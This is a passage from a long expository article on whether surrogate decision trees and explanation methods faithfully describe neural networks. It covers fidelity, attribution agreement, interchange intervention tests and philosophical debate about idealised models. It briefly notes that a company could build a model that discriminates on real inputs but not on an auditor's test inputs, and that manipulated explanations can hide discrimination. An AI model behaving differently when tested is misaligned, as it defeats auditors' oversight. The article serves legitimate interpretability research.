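where $\Delta\mathbf z$ is the change in the model's last internal state, and $\mathbf v$ is the direction that separates "yes" from "no". A deletion can change the internal state a lot without affecting the answer, if the change is at right angles to $\mathbf v$.

Chlenski and colleagues measure agreement by the squared correlation, $r^2$, which is 1 when one model's values are an exact linear function of the other's. They call this fidelity too, but it is not the share of matching answers. The table gives the median $r^2$ over pairs drawn from five open models.

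| What is compared | Median $r^2$ |
|---|---|
| Predictions (log-odds) | 0.65 |
| Attributions | 0.40 |
| Attention patterns | 0.90 |
| Size of the internal change after a deletion | 0.84 |
| Direction of that change relative to $\mathbf v$ | 0.20 |

Across all eleven models, including closed ones, median agreement was 0.72 for predictions and 0.45 for attributions. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, attribution agreement fell to 0.17, while prediction agreement stayed at 0.72. Predictions agreed more than attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons across seven test settings.

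The models had very similar attention patterns, but in the typical pair, one model's attention explained less than 1% of the variation in the other's attributions. So even a strong resemblance between models' internals may have little to do with what produces their answers.

The gap between predictions and attributions partly reflects how the researchers measured it. Two models that usually answer correctly will both have high log-odds when the right answer is "yes" and low log-odds when it is "no", which alone produces a high correlation between their predictions. The median correlations for predictions and attributions were 0.50 and 0.43 among questions whose right answer is "yes", and 0.41 and 0.43 among those whose right answer is "no". When both models were right, attributions agreed more than predictions did. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that overall agreement in predictions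 is a poor guide to agreement in attributions than it does that models usually reach the same answer for different reasons.

A surrogate can also be reliable for some inputs and not others. Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, was the best available surrogate for GPT-4o. On the one-third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen identified the most influential sentence for GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 29% for guessing. On the other two-thirds, it did so 47% of the time. The strength of Qwen's overall prediction did not help identify the questions on which Qwen was a reliable surrogate.

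However, *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) compared many surrogates of a computer simulation and found that those with more similar predictions also had more similar attributions. It argues that when diverse surrogates agree on both, a shared error is unlikely to be the reason. But surrogates trained on the same data can share an error that comes from the data. If postcode tracks race in every training example, ten different surrogates may all rely on postcode.

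### What wider sampling and attribution checks can catch

Someone who trusts surrogates could reply that better testing would catch most of these errors, and it would catch the one in the postcode tree. An auditor could take applicants with high incomes and find that changing only their race changes the network's answer, while changing only their postcode does not.

TREPAN does something similar when it draws each feature separately. This would help here because it breaks the link between postcode and race, though Craven considered it a limitation. On inputs drawn this way, the postcode tree would disagree with the network on half of the high-income cases.

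Asking the right questions also helped people in the bail study. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more participants explore the model interactively, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of the six trusted the model.

Another method, AXE, tests an explanation's list of important features. Introduced in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025), it measures how well those features predict the model's answers, using the most similar cases in the data. In tests on credit and criminal justice models that discriminated by gender or race, manipulated explanations pointed to harmless features instead. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that AXE always gave the correct explanation a better score. However, AXE uses only real data, so it can't distinguish between two features that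 always occur together. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's example with identical features, it would give the true and false explanations the same score.

Changing one feature at a time avoids that problem but creates others. The network may never have encountered the resulting combinations of features, so its outputs for them may be poor evidence of how it treats real people. A dishonest company can also build a model that discriminates on realistic inputs but not on the artificial ones an auditor is likely to try.

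If race is not an input, nobody can change it separately. A network that reads application letters might still infer race from names and phrasing. Varying the text could show that names affect the output, but not whether the network combines these clues into a representation of race or uses each one on its own.

When two orders of decisions give the same outputs, as with the bank's rule about income and debt, sampling cannot reveal that the tree has the order wrong. Attributions computed from those outputs are also the same for both orders, because they depend only on how the output changes with the input.

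## Testing the proposed decisions by intervening inside the network

A researcher with access to a network can change its internal state partway through a computation and check whether the answer changes as the tree predicts.

### Turning a tree into predictions

Researchers describe such experiments with causal models, which consist of variables and a rule for computing each one from the variables before it. A network already has this form. In a small example from *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), one rule computes the first hidden layer's activations from the input, another computes the second layer's activations from the first's, and the last computes the output. An intervention overwrites one of these values, and the network computes everything after it as usual. In an example from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*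 (2023), a network that receives "false, true" outputs −1.2, which stands for "false". Setting one of its hidden units to 1.34 instead of −0.34 raises the output to 0.48, which stands for "true".

Treating each node's decision as a variable turns a tree into a causal model. The tree for cats, dogs, cars and planes has three variables: animal or vehicle, cat or dog, and car or plane. The answer is the cat-or-dog decision if the root's decision is "animal", and the car-or-plane decision if it is "vehicle". A node's test usually gives a result even on inputs that never reach the node, so the cat-or-dog variable also has a value for a photograph of a car.

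The next step is to propose an alignment, which states what part of the network's internal state corresponds to each variable. An interchange intervention then tests it:

1. Run the network on one input, the source, and record the state of the aligned part.
2. Run the network on another input, the base, but replace the state of that part with the recorded one.
3. Do the same in the tree, by giving the base the decision that the node makes for the source.
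4. Compare the two answers.

| Base | Source | Decision swapped | Answer the tree predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Dog | Animal or vehicle | Cat |
| Cat | Dog | Cat or dog | Dog |
| Cat | Car | Animal or vehicle | Car or plane |
| Car | Dog | Cat or dog | Car |

In the third row, the exact answer depends on which branch a cat takes at the car-or-plane node. A network that never makes the car-or-plane distinction for cats could give either answer, so a fair test would accept both.

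The last row follows from the tree's order. After the path takes the "vehicle" branch at the root, the tree doesn't use the choice between cat and dog, so swapping that choice must change nothing. *Active learning of causal probability trees* (2022) defines interventions on a tree with the same consequence. An intervention forces the path to take a given branch at the node where the variable is decided, so it doesn't affect a path that never reaches that node.

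A network that scores all the classes in parallel can fail this test. Suppose its logits for a photograph of a car are 0.4 for cat, 0.2 for dog, 3.0 for car and 1.0 for plane, and its logits for a photograph of a dog include 1.0 for cat and 4.0 for dog. If the alignment consists of the cat and dog logits, the swap copies their values from the run on the dog into the run on the car. Dog then has the highest logit, so the network outputs "dog" where the tree predicts "car".

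The result depends on the alignment, though. If the swap copies only the difference between the cat and dog logits and leaves their average unchanged, cat gets −1.2 and dog gets 1.8, so the answer is still "car", as the tree predicts. A failed swap is therefore evidence against the combination of tree and alignment, and the same tree may pass with a different alignment.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

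Let $N(b;\,Z\leftarrow s)$ be the network's answer on base $b$ when part $Z$ has the state it has on source $s$, and let $T(b;\,V\leftarrow s)$ be the tree's answer after the same swap of variable $V$. Over $n$ pairs of inputs, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the two agree:

$$\text{IIA}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb 1\big[N(b_i;\,Z\leftarrow s_i)=T(b_i;\,V\leftarrow s_i)\big]$$

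When the source and the base are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the test only checks whether the tree and the network give the same output, which is what fidelity measures. An IIA of 100% on every possible pair therefore implies a fidelity of 100%, but a fidelity of 100% implies nothing about pairs of different inputs. If the IIA is 100% on every pair, the tree is a causal abstraction of the network for the variable tested. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory behind this term, which defines when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one.

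A high IIA can mean very little, because many swaps should not change the answer. Suppose that each decision in the four-class tree is equally likely to go either way, independently of the others. Swapping the cat-or-dog decision should change the answer only if the base is an animal and the source's decision differs from the base's, which happens in a quarter of cases. If the network's ordinary answers match the tree's, a part of the network that has no effect on the answer would have an IIA of 75%. For a node four levels below the root, which one input in 16 reaches, such a part would have an IIA of about 97%.

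*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory does not specify which interventions to evaluate. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), which tested models that judge how two sentences are logically related, focused on pairs of inputs where the swap should change the answer. For a tree, swaps that should leave the answer unchanged also matter because they test whether the root controls the later decisions. It would be best to report the two groups separately.

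### A correct network that fails

Geiger and Wu's group gives an example small enough to check by hand. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, describe a network that answers "true" only if both of its inputs are true. This is the same rule as the bank's, with 1 for high income in the first input and 1 for low debt in the second. The network has two hidden units:

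$$h_1=0.45x_1+0.05x_2,\qquad h_2=0.05x_1+0.5x_2$$

It approves the loan if $h_1+h_2-1$ is above 0.

| Income | Debt | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1+h_2-1$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | Approve |
| High | High | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | Refuse |
| Low | Low | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | Refuse |
| Low | High | 0 | 0 | −1 | Refuse |

The network is right on all four inputs. The proposed alignment matches $h_1$ with the income decision and $h_2$ with the debt decision. Each unit has 16 ordered pairs of base and source, which makes 32 swaps in total.

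In one swap, the base is the applicant with low income and low debt, and the source is the applicant with high income and high debt. Swapping the income decision gives the rule high income from the source and low debt from the base, so it predicts approval. The network has $h_1=0.45$ and $h_2=0.50$, which gives −0.05, so it predicts refusal. The network disagrees with the rule on six of the 32 swaps, so its IIA is 81.25%.

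That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a network that always refused would score 75%. The rule predicts approval after eight of the swaps, but the network approves after only two of those eight. Of the eight swaps that should change the base's answer, the network gets four right.

This happens because each unit contains a little of the other input. When income is high and debt is low, the two main contributions add up to only 0.95, and the network reaches its threshold because of the two extra contributions of 0.05. The network doesn't check income and debt separately, although you can't tell this from its answers.

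The failures matter even though no real applicant produces the combinations of activations at which they occur, because the process claim is about what the network would do if one of its decisions were different. Geiger and colleagues hold that having a causal structure consists in facts of this kind. The failures matter less when a swap puts a large network into a state very unlike any it normally reaches, since its behaviour there may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary inputs.

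A perfect IIA would not show which of the bank's two tests comes first either. After a swap of the income decision, both the income-first tree and the debt-first tree approve if the source's income is high and the base's debt is low. The two trees make the same prediction for every swap, so IIA on the final answer cannot distinguish them. That would require changing the income decision and checking whether the part of the network aligned with debt changes too. In the network above, neither unit feeds into the other, so neither order describes it.

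### The Alpaca experiment

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known test of this kind on a language model. The model was Alpaca, which has 7 billion parameters and is small and long outdated by current standards. The prompts told Alpaca to say yes if a price lay between two given amounts, and no otherwise. The amounts ranged from $0 to $9.99, and the gap between the two bounds was between $2.50 and $7.50 because Alpaca made too many errors with smaller or larger gaps. Within these limits, Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

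Wu and colleagues proposed four processes that could produce the answers:

- **Left boundary.** Check whether the price is above the lower bound, then use this result together with the upper bound.
- **Both boundaries.** Check each bound separately, and say yes if the price passes both checks.
- **Midpoint.** Find the point halfway between the bounds, and say yes if the price is no further from it than half the gap.
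- **Interval.** Store the two bounds as a single item, and check whether the price falls inside.

All four always give the correct answer, so each agrees with Alpaca on the same 85% of prompts. We can't use fidelity to choose between them, but they make different predictions about swaps. Suppose the base prompt has a price of 2.00 with bounds of 3.50 and 8.50, and the source prompt has a price of 9.50 with bounds of 4.00 and 9.00. The correct answer to both is "no".

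| What is swapped | Effect on the base | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| The lower-bound check | The price now counts as above the lower bound, and it is below 8.50 | Yes |
| The midpoint | The midpoint is now 6.50, which is 4.50 away from the price | No |
| The interval | The bounds are now 4.00 and 9.00 | No |

If Alpaca answers "yes" after the swap, it can't be because the swap copied over the source's answer, since that was "no" as well.

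The hard part is finding where Alpaca might store such a variable. A decision can be spread across many units, none of which represents it alone. *Finding Alignments* dealt with this by learning a rotation, which expresses the same activations in new coordinates, and swapping some of those coordinates. If $\mathbf h_b$ and $\mathbf h_s$ are the activations on the base and the source, $R$ is the rotation, and $\mathbf m$ has a 1 for every coordinate to be swapped and a 0 for the rest, the new state is

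$$\mathbf h'=R^{-1}\big((1-\mathbf m)\circ R\,\mathbf h_b+\mathbf m\circ R\,\mathbf h_s\big)$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Wu and colleagues extended the method so that it also learns how many coordinates to swap. For Alpaca, the rotation acts on 4,096 activations and has 16.8 million entries. Gradient descent adjusts it until the network's answers after swaps match the proposed process as closely as possible, while Alpaca's own weights stay fixed.

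They repeated this search at seven of Alpaca's 32 layers and at each position in the prompt from the first digit of the price onwards. They ran it three times with different random seeds and reported the best result.

| Proposed process | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Both boundaries | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
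| Interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The midpoint's IIA of 0.70 is only about 0.10 higher than random rotations achieve, while the boundary checks beat them by 0.36 to 0.40. The IIA for the left boundary is even higher than Alpaca's accuracy, which is possible because a swap sometimes puts the model into a state from which it answers more accurately.

Wu and colleagues then checked whether the alignments still worked on prompts unlike those used to find them. An alignment for the left boundary, learned with the bounds fixed at 5.49 and 8.49, had an IIA of 0.94 with those bounds and 0.95 with bounds of 2.51 and 5.51. An alignment for both boundaries kept an IIA of 0.83 both when they put irrelevant text in front of the instruction and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". These results would be hard to explain if the rotation had merely memorised which swaps should give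 which answer.

The search also suggested where the checks happen. The alignments for the boundary checks worked well around layer 10, shortly after the price in the prompt, and again at the last position before the answer. In successful runs, each variable took up only 5% to 10% of the coordinates.

On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca got wrong, the highest IIA for both boundaries was still 0.71, and IIA peaked in much the same places as before. Wu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly misses the right answer. So a surrogate tree that never makes Alpaca's mistakes could be right about some of Alpaca's intermediate steps even when it mispredicts Alpaca's answer.

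The evidence against the midpoint and the interval is weaker than the evidence for the boundary checks. Wu and colleagues say that a failed search doesn't prove a structure is missing, because the network might store it in a form that no rotation isolates. Also, the midpoint and the interval depend only on the bounds, which come before the price in the prompt. Alpaca could have computed and stored them at earlier positions, most of which the search did not cover.

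A decision tree could apply the two boundary checks by testing whether the price is above the lower bound and, if it is, whether it is below the upper bound. The experiment supports the claim that Alpaca made both decisions, but not that it made them in sequence. The answer is "yes" only if both checks succeed, so a tree that starts with the upper bound makes the same predictions about every swap, as with the bank's rule. Wu and colleagues also looked for both checks in the same layer and position, so the locations don't show which came first.

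### Alignments that do the computing themselves

Geiger and colleagues write that this kind of analysis determines how a network actually achieves its behaviour, not just how it might. Later work has made that claim harder to defend, because the alignment can help a network pass the test.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible function may serve as an alignment, any process that solves a task can be aligned with any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different states at every layer, that every layer has some state leading to each possible answer, and that the network has enough layers and units to hold the process's variables in the right order.

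The theorem holds because, if each input produces a different state, a complicated enough alignment can identify the input from the state, compute the proposed variable by itself, and then select a state that makes the network give the predicted answer. The network only has to convert that state into an answer. The income-first tree, the debt-first tree and any other tree that solves the task would therefore all pass.

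Sutter and colleagues also found such alignments in practice, using small reversible networks as the alignment functions. They tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences that introduce two people and then have one give something to the other. The model has to supply the recipient's name. The proposed process has one variable, which records whether the two names come in the same order when they appear again. With a flexible alignment, the IIA reached 100% in untrained models with random weights. The alignment also worked in trained models too small to do the task.

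In another experiment, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of vectors were alike, meaning that the vectors matched within both pairs or within neither. With rotations, the IIA for the proposed comparisons fell substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stopped keeping them separate. With flexible alignments, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so there was no longer a drop to suggest this. For a different process, which copied the first vector, the IIA stayed near 50% whatever the alignment. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to alignment functions that were too small, so an alignment that the theorem guarantees in principle can still be hard to find.

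Restricting the alignment to rotations or other linear functions, which can do much less computing of their own, seems to help. As the largest of the Pythia models learned the task during training, the IIA of a linear alignment rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, whereas the most flexible alignment scored nearly 100% throughout. But the restriction assumes that networks store decisions linearly, and there is evidence that they store some information in other ways, so a linear test can miss a decision that the network makes.

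Another reply is to test the alignment on inputs that differ from those used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues learned the flexible alignment on one set of names and tested it on a completely different set, the IIA was low. The proof guarantees that a suitable alignment exists for a given set of inputs, but not that an alignment learned from some inputs will work on others.

A third check is to repeat the search in an untrained network, as Wu and colleagues had already done. They looked for the boundary checks in a model with Alpaca's design but random weights, which got almost none of the price questions right. Its alignments still reached IIAs of up to 69%, about the score from always giving the most common answer. Its IIA dropped to 0% on all the tests with changed prompts, whereas Alpaca's had barely changed. So a network's IIA is most informative when an untrained network, given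 the same kind of alignment, scores much lower on new inputs.

### Joining two unrelated directions

Even when the alignment is linear, a false hypothesis can pass the test. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show how this happens in *Parasite Features*. They start with the deliberately absurd hypothesis that a language model chooses between a singular and a plural verb based on the gender of the sentence's subject, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are".

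In a hypothetical model, a number $n$ in the state controls the verb, with positive values giving a plural. The model also has a unit $g$ that is −1 for men and +1 for women but has no connections to anything later in the model, so it cannot affect the model's answers. For a sentence about one man or one woman, $n$ is −0.5, so the verb is singular.

Now rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, so that the new ones are

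$$u=\frac{g+n}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{g-n}{\sqrt2}$$

and swap $u$ from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man. Because $u$ combines the two values, the difference in $g$ spills over into $n$. After the swap, $n$ is 0.5 and the verb becomes plural, just as the absurd hypothesis predicts. Without the swap, gender had no route by which it could influence the verb.

A proposed decision can pass the intervention test if one direction inside the network separates the inputs and another changes the output. Sutter and colleagues prove that whenever the inputs are separated cleanly enough, some linear alignment joins two such directions and passes the test. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In experiments with Pythia, a language model with 1 billion parameters, they used a rotation followed by a linear function of two coordinates. Swapping subject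 gender inside the model then affected the verb strongly, and more than it did with rotations alone.

The same thing happened with a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a 1 from the ones column to the tens column. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model answers over 99% of such sums correctly, and the hypothesis, proposed in a published benchmark, is that it represents the carried 1 as a separate variable. If so, replacing that variable's value with its value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not produce this change reliably, but the slightly more flexible alignment could.

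Sutter and colleagues then deleted the two coordinates that the alignment used. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and deleting random pairs of coordinates left it at 99.1%. The model could therefore add almost as well without the alignment's coordinates, even though they could change the answer in the predicted way. This is strong but not conclusive evidence against the alignment, because language models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. The result also doesn't show whether Llama represents the carried 1 in some other form.

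A second check compares the direction that separates the inputs with the direction that changes the answer. In the two false cases, these directions were at right angles. For something the model really does, matching the verb to a singular or plural subject, they could line up.

This problem could easily affect trees over classes. A network that distinguishes cats from cars will almost certainly have one direction that separates animals from vehicles and another that raises the scores of all vehicles. An alignment could combine these two directions and make it look as if the network's answer is controlled by a decision between animal and vehicle.

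In an earlier dispute over a related kind of false pass, Makelov and colleagues showed that swaps can work by activating a normally dormant pathway, and argued that the resulting explanations are unfaithful. Wu and co-authors replied that an alignment using directions that activate such a pathway isn't necessarily wrong about the network. *Parasite Features* treats Makelov's cases as special cases of its own, and concludes that matching a process under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for describing the network faithfully.

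### Several explanations that all pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that a single network can appear to carry out several different processes, even when the alignments are simple. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute whether exactly one of its two inputs was 1. The network was small enough for them to try every group of units as the location of each variable and every suitable way of dividing the activations into 0s and 1s.

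Only two candidate processes were tested, each a different combination of simple logical steps. Both had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. Counting each possible placement of the steps in the network separately, there were 159 perfect alignments.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with many networks of different sizes. Among networks with at least one perfect alignment, the median number of such alignments rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect alignment. The number fell as networks had to learn more logical functions at once, but it stopped falling at about four functions.

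Some of these alternatives would barely weaken a process claim. If two alignments place the same decision in different units, the network may store it twice, and the tree would still describe the decisions correctly. It is a bigger problem if two different processes both pass the test, since the test was supposed to distinguish between processes that have the same outputs.

One response Méloux and colleagues consider is to accept more than one explanation as valid, provided that each predicts what the network does and allows people to control it. They compare this with classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different entities but predict the same results. This response makes sense for someone who wants to predict or control the network, but it means giving up the process claim that the network follows one particular sequence.

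Another response is to require that an explanation also account for all the parts of the network that nobody has aligned with a variable, or that there be evidence that those parts don't affect the answer. IIA doesn't test them. Choosing the simplest explanation that passes is unlikely to be enough, because simplicity did not narrow the explanations to one in these experiments.

It is unclear how far the results carry over to large networks trained on rich data. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why. There is some reason for hope, because the number of alternatives fell when networks learned several functions, and two of the four candidates in the Alpaca experiment did clearly worse. But the other two, the left-boundary process and the one with both boundaries, both scored well, and Wu and colleagues note that even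 a perfect score may not identify the only correct description.

### Training a network to pass

A researcher can also use swaps to change a network instead of testing it. Geiger and colleagues call this interchange intervention training. They choose a process and an alignment, carry out swaps during training, and adjust the weights whenever the network's answer differs from the process's. For a process $C$ with one variable $V$, aligned with part $Z$ of the network, the loss is

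$$\mathcal L=\sum_{b,s}\text{Loss}\big(C(b;\,V\leftarrow s),\;N(b;\,Z\leftarrow s)\big)$$

If it reaches zero, the process is a causal abstraction of the network. In the two-unit example, a single update raised the IIA from 81.25% to 100% without changing any of the four answers.

One of their larger tasks branches like a tree. The input is a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the others is the answer: the top right for 0 to 3, the bottom left for 4 to 6, and the bottom right for 7 to 9. If the top-left digit is 5, the answer is the bottom-left digit, so swapping the network's state for the top-right digit must not change the answer. Swapping the state for the top-left digit can change which corner holds the answer. On this task and two language tasks, networks trained with swaps generalised better and matched the intended process more closely than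 networks trained with extra data or extra prediction tasks.

*CAuSE* (2025) uses the same kind of loss to make one model a causal abstraction of another, comparing their output probabilities after matching swaps. This is closer to ordinary distillation, which also compares outputs but without interventions.

A network could be trained in this way to make a tree's decisions. This would constrain the network much more than the tree supervision loss for neural-backed trees, which depends only on the final scores. But with either method, success would give no evidence about the original network. The retrained network's IIA, like any other, would also need to be checked on new inputs.

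### What a test of a distilled tree would involve

No one seems to have published an intervention test of a distilled or neural-backed tree. Wan and colleagues' test of what a node means comes closest, but it changes the images rather than directly changing the network's internal state.

The final layer of a neural-backed tree is easy to align with the tree, because every node's decision is a known function of the logits. But if the system uses hard inference, a test there would be pointless, since the tree is the last step and passes by construction. A test at an earlier layer would be informative. For example, at layer 97 of a ResNet152, Doimo and colleagues found one cluster of mostly animals and one of mostly artifacts. A researcher could take a picture of a cat and a picture of a truck and swap their activations along the directions that separate these clusters. If the network still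 answered "cat" for the cat picture, this would count against the claim that its answer depends on an animal-or-vehicle decision stored in those directions.

Trees fitted to tables of data are hard to test in practice because each node needs its own alignment. A TREPAN tree with 15 internal nodes has 15 variables, and in the Alpaca experiment, the IIA was already slightly lower for two variables than for one. The trees with about 1,800 nodes in the multi-agent work would be too large to test in full, though one could still test the first few decisions.

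*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out that the researcher supplies the structure that such a method tests or imposes. If the researcher tests only the distilled tree, a high IIA can't show whether a rival would have done equally well. A useful rival to a tree over classes would be the same tree with the classes shuffled, for instance with cat and car in one group and dog and plane in the other. If the shuffled tree scored as high as the original, under the same kind of alignment and on new inputs, the original's score would be no reason to believe that the network separates animals from vehicles first.

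## Whether a surrogate can explain without describing the process

Nobody seems to have tested a distilled tree by intervening inside the network, so for nearly all such trees, the claim that they show how the network decides is unproven. Some critics think people who use the trees anyway should stop presenting them as explanations. Defenders reply that physics has many models that are false in detail but still explain things. For some uses, it doesn't matter who is right.

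### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The best-known critic is the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), "Explanations must be wrong." She argues that if a second model were completely faithful to the original, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original. If a tenth of the explanations are wrong and users can't tell which tenth, they can't rely on any of them.

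Taken literally, the argument that a perfectly faithful explanation would make the network unnecessary overlooks exact conversions. A tree built from a network's own units can match it on every input and still be far too large to read, so people still have reason to want a simpler explanation. The argument works better for small trees. If a readable tree matched a bank's network on every input, the bank could use the tree instead.

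Rudin's more important objection applies even when the outputs match almost perfectly, because the surrogate and the original model may use completely different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores. Race mattered in that model even after it accounted for age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin answers that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. If a score falls with age along a curve and the surrogate can only fit a straight line, the surrogate can wrongly attribute part of the effect of age to a feature correlated with it, such as race.

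The surrogate with the postcode test hid a network's use of race. ProPublica's surrogate may have done the opposite and shown COMPAS using race when it doesn't. Rudin claims only that this is possible, and outsiders can't check by reading the model because it is secret. Her point is also about what COMPAS computes, and its scores could be worse for one group than another even if it never used race.

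Rudin proposes calling surrogate models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions from the start. She argues that interpretable models are often just as accurate when the data consist of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other, and her team gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data than by changing algorithms. For predicting rearrest, three rules about age and past crimes were as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Using more factors also makes data entry errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error.

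The older results on trees are more mixed. On heart disease, an ordinary tree was much less accurate than the network, but TREPAN's distilled tree closed most of the gap. Distillation can therefore help people follow Rudin's advice if they then discard the network, as Frosst and Hinton intended. Sometimes the distilled tree is still much less accurate than the network, as their letter-recognition tree was.

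### Surrogates as idealised models

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends surrogates against what he calls the rationalisation objection. According to this objection, explanation models probably provide little understanding because they work differently from the models they explain and sometimes give different answers. Fleisher accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows, since successful scientific models have the same defects.

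The ideal gas law assumes that molecules do not interact, although they do, and its predictions are poor at high pressure. Someone who learns the law still understands something true about gases, including that the interactions hardly matter at low pressure. Another of Fleisher's examples is a model of why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours, which assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions are wildly false, but they remove other influences on evolution, so biologists can see how sharing pays off in the long run.

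According to Fleisher, useful idealisations make a model simpler, show which factors don't matter by setting their influence to zero, and direct attention to one causal pattern among many. He argues that LIME's simple linear models do all of this. In one case, LIME showed that a classifier was using the snow in the picture to tell wolves from huskies. The developers learned what was wrong with the classifier even though it didn't compute anything like LIME's formula.

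Fleisher concedes that anyone can write down a simple, false model, so these features count in a model's favour only if it also fits the observations and predicts well. He also admits that LIME often disagrees with other methods about the same prediction, and that successful uses may be rare at present. He defends the approach in principle, and although his argument is about LIME, nothing in it excludes trees.

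### When the tree names the wrong input

The postcode tree is a hard case for this defence. It is simple, treats race as having no influence and directs attention to two features, so it has every benefit on Fleisher's list, and its fidelity is 98%. But it hides the network's use of race, which is what a regulator most needs to know about.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, offers a way to tell such cases apart. She contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, which assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This made the calculations easier, but it shifted blame from highways to farms, and the modellers later dropped it. On the view of idealisation that Sullivan applies, a model may distort only what makes no difference to the outcome. She considers two tests of this for a black box $b$ and an explanation model $e$:

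$$\text{map:}\quad b(x)=e(x)\ \text{ for all } x$$

$$\text{elimination:}\quad b(X-Y)=b(X)\ \text{ for all } Y\subset I_e$$

Here $X$ is the set of input features, and $I_e$ contains the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. The map test requires a fidelity of 100%. The elimination test requires that the black box still give the same answer without the features in $I_e$. Either requirement can be relaxed to hold only with some minimum probability, though Sullivan doubts that 80% would be enough to support a causal claim.

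Suppose the postcode tree tests income first, and the elimination test removes race by checking whether the network gives the same answer for both groups. The tree passes for the 600 applicants with low incomes, because their path mentions only income and the network refuses them whatever their race or postcode. It fails for the 400 applicants with high incomes, because changing their race always changes the network's answer. The tree therefore passes for only 60% of applicants, even though its fidelity is 98%.

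Fleisher can accept this verdict. In his account, an explanation gives information about causal patterns, meaning how the outcome would change if someone changed one factor and held the others fixed. Changing an applicant's postcode never changes the network's answer, so the postcode tree replaces a real cause with something that has no effect. The bat model, by contrast, leaves out real causes to isolate another real cause. Fleisher also holds that a bank owes a rejected applicant a true explanation of what drove the decision.

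A tree therefore needs more than high fidelity to count as a good idealisation. In the cases it covers, the network's answer must depend on every input the tree names and on no others, and the tree's users must know which cases those are. Physicists know roughly where the ideal gas law stops being accurate and can calculate corrections. With a tree, somebody has to find the limits by testing the network.

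Even a tree that passes all this doesn't support the process claim. The income-first and debt-first trees for the bank's loan rule give different reasons for refusing an applicant with low income and high debt. Both trees pass the elimination test because either reason is enough for a refusal, so passing can't show which order, if either, the network uses. Neither path tells the applicant how to get the loan, since an applicant who fixed only the named problem would still be refused for the other.

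Some people want to go further and use a surrogate to learn about the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly accurate network with a perfectly faithful explanation can't establish how the phenomenon works. Accuracy is measured against the phenomenon's outcomes and faithfulness against the network, so neither is a test of the phenomenon's causes. Frosst and Hinton drew a conclusion about the world in this way when they inferred from a tree's first split that there are two types of Connect 4 game. By Oh and Jin's standard, their conclusion is a hypothesis to test on the game.

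*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) is more hopeful about such explanations in biomedical research, but sets similar conditions. Researchers must admit that the explanations are approximate and must validate them empirically. Knoks and Raleigh (2025), in *Skepticism about Post-hoc Explainability and Idealized Models*, take up the comparison with scientific models, and Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Christian Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, defend such explanations in medicine.

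### Records and proofs

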